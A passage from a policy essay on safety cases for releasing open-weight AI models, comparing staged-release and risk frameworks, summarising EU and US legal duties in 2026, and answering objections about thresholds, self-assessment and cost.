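Staged release lets a developer learn about a model before losing the ability to withdraw it. Thinking Machines Lab proposes choosing, at each step, the most open option the evidence supports. Trusted defenders might get hosted access first, to find and fix flaws. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. The company stresses that the sequence need not end in open weights.

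Hosted fine-tuning is a useful intermediate step because users can adapt the model while the company keeps control of it. It carries more risk than a service that only answers prompts, but less than publishing the weights. Thinking Machines Lab runs a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this part of the plan.

The company openly leaves four questions unanswered:

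- What evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next?
- How should uncertainty affect that decision?
- What changes in capability or accessibility should pause the process?
- How should anyone measure whether society is ready?

These are the hardest parts of a safety case, and they matter most at the final step. Monitored public access shows how people misuse a hosted model whose safeguards still work, but it shows much less about what they would do with an unmonitored copy whose safeguards have been removed. A smooth hosted launch is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe to publish, and a developer still needs the worst-case tests.

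The table compares both approaches with the seven parts of a sufficient case.

| Part | Concordia AI and Z.ai | Thinking Machines Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Named harms and limits | Names the harms and adopts red lines from a companion framework, but has no separate figures for open weights | Names the harms, but has published no limits |
| Worst-case variants | Requires malicious fine-tuning and other tampering | Tested helpful-only variants of Inkling |
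| Elicitation budget | Describes four tiers of attacker, without sums | Not stated |
| Margin for later improvement | Calls for more cautious thresholds, without a size | Not stated |
| Cumulative risk | Periodic review of the overall trend | Compares each model with existing open-weight models |
| Independent testers with full weights | Calls for audits with full access | Four organisations tested Inkling early, but the form of access is unclear |
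| Conditions that stop release | Crossing a red line | Promised for a later framework |

The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework covers more of the parts, but it recommends a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions, so two honest developers could apply it to the same model and place it in different zones. OpenAI gave METR a similar answer about gpt-oss, which leaves outsiders with the same difficulty.

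### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act applies to open-weight models. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines. Developers of genuinely open-source models don't have to maintain technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, but BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* notes that they must still obey copyright law and summarise their training data. These exemptions apply only if the model is free of charge, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

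These exemptions do not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of these models must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure safety and security, even if the model is open source. Under the Act's Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show compliance, those steps include evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model can take on a developer's duties, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, but removing refusals takes far less than that.

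US federal law does not require open-weight developers to test a model before release. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary testing scheme and ruled out mandatory approval (The Decoder, *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*). In August, The Wall Street Journal reported that the scheme covers only the most capable closed US models (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The government had still not published the scheme by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

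Some states go further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to disclose how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. A federal executive order that month started a process that could lead to court challenges to state AI laws, but according to Mondaq's *March 2026*, the order does not itself cancel any.

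### Objections

**Thresholds are guesses.** Buhl and colleagues illustrate a safety case with a risk limit of one in 10 million per year that a system causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. No test can measure a risk that small. Suppose reviewers are 90 percent confident that a model is below a capability threshold, and think a model above it would add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of such an event. The expected increase is 0.1 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times the risk limit. Even at 99 percent confidence, it is ten times the risk limit.

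A published limit lets biologists or security experts argue that it is too high, and lets everyone see whether the developer kept to it. The objection is right that such a figure would give a false impression of precision, but developers who publish no threshold are guessing too, and nobody else can check their guess. How much risk to accept is a political choice as well as a technical one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that whether the benefits of releasing a model outweigh the added risk depends on decision-makers' risk tolerance.

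**Developers assess their own models.** Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss under its own framework, without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

Independent testers address part of this problem, provided they have the weights and can publish their results, but someone also has to be able to act on what they find. On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent some developers legally binding questions about safety, security and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But the office's evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A unit that small could still check whether a developer set its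 limits in advance and gave outside testers the weights, which takes much less work than repeating the tests.

**Strict safety cases favour closed companies.** The Decoder notes that mandatory reviews before release would suit large, well-funded firms and could shut cheaper Chinese open models out of the US market. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers in December 2026 to preserve access to open weights, which it says lower the cost of AI across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

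The cost of a safety case should therefore depend on the model. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) discusses how regulators can manage risk without holding back innovation. For a small model that scores far below every limit, a short report on a helpful-only variant may be enough. Testing is a minor expense for a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A $5 million programme would add 2.5 percent to the cost of a $200 million model.

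Developers of closed models should have to make a safety case too, though they will find it easier to justify releasing a very capable model because they can do more after release. A fair standard would reflect that difference. Open-weight developers could narrow the gap by helping to fund the defences their releases depend on, such as software patching and DNA screening.
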